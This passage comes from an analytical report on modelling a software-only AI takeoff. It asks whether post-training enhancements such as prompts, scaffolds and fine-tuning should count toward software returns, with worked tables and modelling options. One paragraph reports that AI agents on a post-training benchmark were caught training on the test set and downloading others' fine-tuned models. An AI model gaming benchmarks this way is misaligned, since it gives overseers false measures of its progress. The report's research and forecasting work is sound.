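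But some of the improvement is easy to get. The base models score below random guessing on the science questions because they often fail to answer in the required format. Adding solved examples to the prompt raises their overall average from 7.5% to 18.1% without any training. Opus 4.6 beat this method by only about five points.

The agents also tend to keep adjusting their first idea. Claude Code changed its training strategy in 9.5% of cases, while TrainExplorer, helped by a library of more than 300 research papers, did so in 37.5%. The library contains published methods, so a high score doesn't show that agents can discover new ones. The largest base model has only 4 billion parameters, and some of the training data on the web probably came from stronger models. An agent improving the world's best model would have no stronger model to get data from.

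Rank and colleagues also caught agents training on the test set and downloading models that someone else had fine-tuned. Their benchmark gives such runs the base model's score. A company that measured its automated researchers by benchmark gains alone could mistake this cheating for software progress.

### Objections and replies

**The gains may run out on a fixed base model.** Eth and Davidson, who favour counting the enhancements, accept that methods without long training runs might fail to sustain progress. They reply that developers could also make training runs progressively shorter, so the base model wouldn't have to stay the same for long. Shorter runs could keep progress going, but later enhancements would then depend on pretraining.

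**Many enhancements are narrow**, so a gain on one benchmark can be misleading. An agent raised a Gemma model to 89% on a function-calling test, compared with 67% for Google's own version, but the agent had optimized for that test alone, while Google wanted a model that could do many things. However, a takeoff model mainly needs a measure of how good AI is at AI research, and an enhancement that helped only with research would still strengthen the feedback loop. Narrowness is therefore a good reason to exclude a gain on school mathematics, but not a gain on running machine-learning experiments.

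**Past gains may be one-time.** Developers can adopt majority voting or move compute into neglected reasoning training only once. But individual pretraining improvements are also one-time, and pretraining efficiency keeps rising because researchers find new ones. We can't tell from a few years of data whether researchers will also keep finding new post-training enhancements. For comparison, Forethought cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than a tenfold improvement in algorithms of any kind.

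**Some gains require more compute.** With a fixed amount of compute, a company that relies on extended thinking can run fewer AI researchers. The fixed-budget accounting described earlier avoids this objection because it leaves out gains that depend on extra inference.

**Experiments may also run short of compute.** According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an intelligence explosion requires that research labour can substitute well enough for research compute. If the two have to grow together, millions of AI researchers would be waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues report that the limited data point against a software intelligence explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether experiments must grow that way.

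Small post-training experiments are cheap. A full set of PostTrainBench tasks costs up to $840 in GPU time, plus $600 to $750 for inference with Opus 4.6. But reinforcement learning on larger models can require far more compute. Khatri and colleagues used 400,000 GPU-hours for their experiments. The compute bottleneck therefore still applies to enhancements as a group, though prompts, scaffolds and light fine-tuning may largely avoid it.

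**Post-training relies on people for data.** Developers pay experts to demonstrate tasks, and they build training environments from software that people wrote. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that this source of data runs out once AI surpasses the experts, but expects progress to slow rather than stop, because AI can produce better data through reinforcement learning. This argument is more convincing for AI research than for most other fields, because an agent can change a training program and quickly measure the result, whereas in biology it might have to wait for a laboratory.

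Together, these objections make it hard to defend the assumption that enhancements will keep making a large contribution at the same rate for many years, but none of them justifies setting that contribution to zero.

### Counting the effort as well as the results

Since r is the growth of software divided by the growth of research effort, a modeller who counts the gains from post-training also has to count the people and compute that produced them. Otherwise, r will be too high whenever post-training effort grew faster than other research effort.

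For example, suppose pretraining becomes 2.8 times as efficient over some period while enhancements contribute another factor of two. Cumulative work on pretraining rises from 100 to 200 researcher-years, and work on enhancements from 10 to 100. The table, calculated for this report, shows three ways to estimate r.

| What the modeller counts | Software doublings | Effort doublings | r |
|---|---|---|---|
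| Pretraining gains and pretraining effort | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| All gains, but only pretraining effort | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| All gains and all effort | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

Enhancements still raise r in this example, but by much less than the estimate in the middle row suggests.

Forethought multiplies the gains by 1.45 but leaves its measure of effort, which is based on the number of computer-vision researchers, unchanged. This is valid only if post-training effort grew at about the same rate as the number of those researchers. That seems doubtful for recent years, when developers increased reasoning training tenfold within months.

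Compute needs similar treatment. Extra compute in the final training run isn't software progress, so the modeller should subtract its effect from the gains. Extra compute for experiments is a research input. In Forethought's equations, labour and experiment compute have equal weight at the median values. During steady growth, this implies:

r = growth rate of software/(growth rate of labour + growth rate of experiment compute)

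Suppose that each year software doubles 2.5 times, the number of researchers doubles once, and experiment compute grows 3.3-fold, or about 1.7 doublings. Dividing software doublings by researcher doublings alone gives an r of 2.5, and adding the compute doublings to the divisor lowers it to 0.9. Converting software into parallel copies, as Forethought does, would double both figures (this report's derivation and example).

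Forethought makes a smaller correction for compute, from 4 to 3. By the same formula, this is equivalent to assuming that useful experiment compute grew a third as fast as labour. Forethought argues that the largest experiments needed more compute as available compute grew, so researchers couldn't run more of them. That argument doesn't apply to low-compute experiments with prompts and small models, and researchers could run many more of those.

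Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. To improve on such estimates, they want companies to report how much of their research spending goes to people, to compute for experiments and to compute for running AI researchers. To cover enhancements, the companies would also have to report post-training separately from pretraining.

### A two-part example

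A hypothetical example shows what happens if the enhancements have a ceiling. Pretraining efficiency doubles every 8 months, which is a 2.8-fold gain per year. The gain from enhancements doubles every year until it reaches 8-fold, the most they can provide for a given base model. For now, suppose that new base models have the same ceiling and that the two gains multiply.

Total software efficiency grows 5.7-fold a year for three years. The enhancements then reach their ceiling and growth falls to 2.8-fold.

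| Year | Pretraining | Enhancements | Total | Forecast from a single rate of 5.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 23 | 8 | 181 | 181 |
| 4 | 64 | 8 | 512 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 181 | 8 | 1,448 | 5,793 |
| 6 | 512 | 8 | 4,096 | 32,768 |

The single rate fits the first three years perfectly, so the forecaster can't predict the change from the data. In the fourth year it is twice the actual rate, and the error in the total doubles every year after that.

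A better base model may also raise the ceiling, because it gives the enhancements more ability to draw out. The next table assumes that the ceiling rises smoothly and that enhancements at most double in a year.

| Yearly growth of the ceiling | Enhancements reach the ceiling after | Total growth a year after that |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 2.8-fold |
| 1.25-fold | 4.4 years | 3.5-fold |
| 1.5-fold | 7.2 years | 4.2-fold |
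| 2-fold | Never | 5.7-fold |

In the long run, the gain from enhancements can grow only as fast as its ceiling. If the ceiling doubles every year, a single combined rate is correct. But if new base models already do what old enhancements were for, as happened with chain-of-thought prompts, the ceiling may even fall.

In a takeoff, the enhancements would reach a fixed ceiling much sooner. If automation made all software research eight times as fast, three years of improvement would take four and a half months. In that time, a company could complete about one pretraining run of today's length, so it would soon learn whether the new model had raised the ceiling.

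Reaching the ceiling would also lower r. In the previous section's calculation, the median r was 0.83 without the enhancements. Including them, and assuming they double yearly, raises r to about 1.4 (this report's arithmetic). Progress would therefore accelerate while the enhancements were improving, then slow down once they hit a fixed ceiling. A model that kept r at 1.4 throughout would not show this slowdown. Forethought does reduce r as software improves, but it spreads the decline over all remaining software progress, which it expects to span many orders of magnitude.

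### Four ways to treat the enhancements

A modeller could leave the enhancements out, combine them with pretraining in one rate, give them a separate term with a ceiling, or fit the model to the observed capabilities of finished systems.

| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | Base-model rates have the clearest definition | Misses gains that automated researchers would use |
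| One combined rate | Simple, and includes the whole system | Assumes that enhancements never slow down relative to pretraining |
| Separate terms with a ceiling | Can represent a temporary acceleration | Requires a ceiling that nobody has measured |
| Observed capabilities | Includes enhancements without a separate estimate | Doesn't separate software from growing compute |

In the two-part example, a forecast that leaves out the enhancements is eight times too low by the third year, after which the error stops growing. A forecast that uses the combined rate is exact until the third year but eight times too high by the sixth. If the forecast begins in the third year, however, the pretraining rate is exactly right and the combined rate is wrong from the start. The best choice therefore depends on how much the enhancements can still improve when the forecast begins.

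A fit to observed capabilities, like a forecast from METR's time horizons, works only while compute and software keep growing together, so it can't be used for a software-only takeoff. The fitted trend, like the combined rate, could also include a temporary burst of enhancements.

Separate terms for post-training enhancements and other software progress are the best choice for modelling a software-only takeoff, even though the modeller has to guess the ceiling on gains from enhancements. A combined rate also assumes something about the ceiling, that it rises fast enough never to matter. Separate terms let readers see the assumption and try a lower ceiling. The modeller should measure both terms at a fixed inference budget and match each one to its own research effort. If the forecast accelerates only with a high ceiling, the modeller should report that alongside the result.
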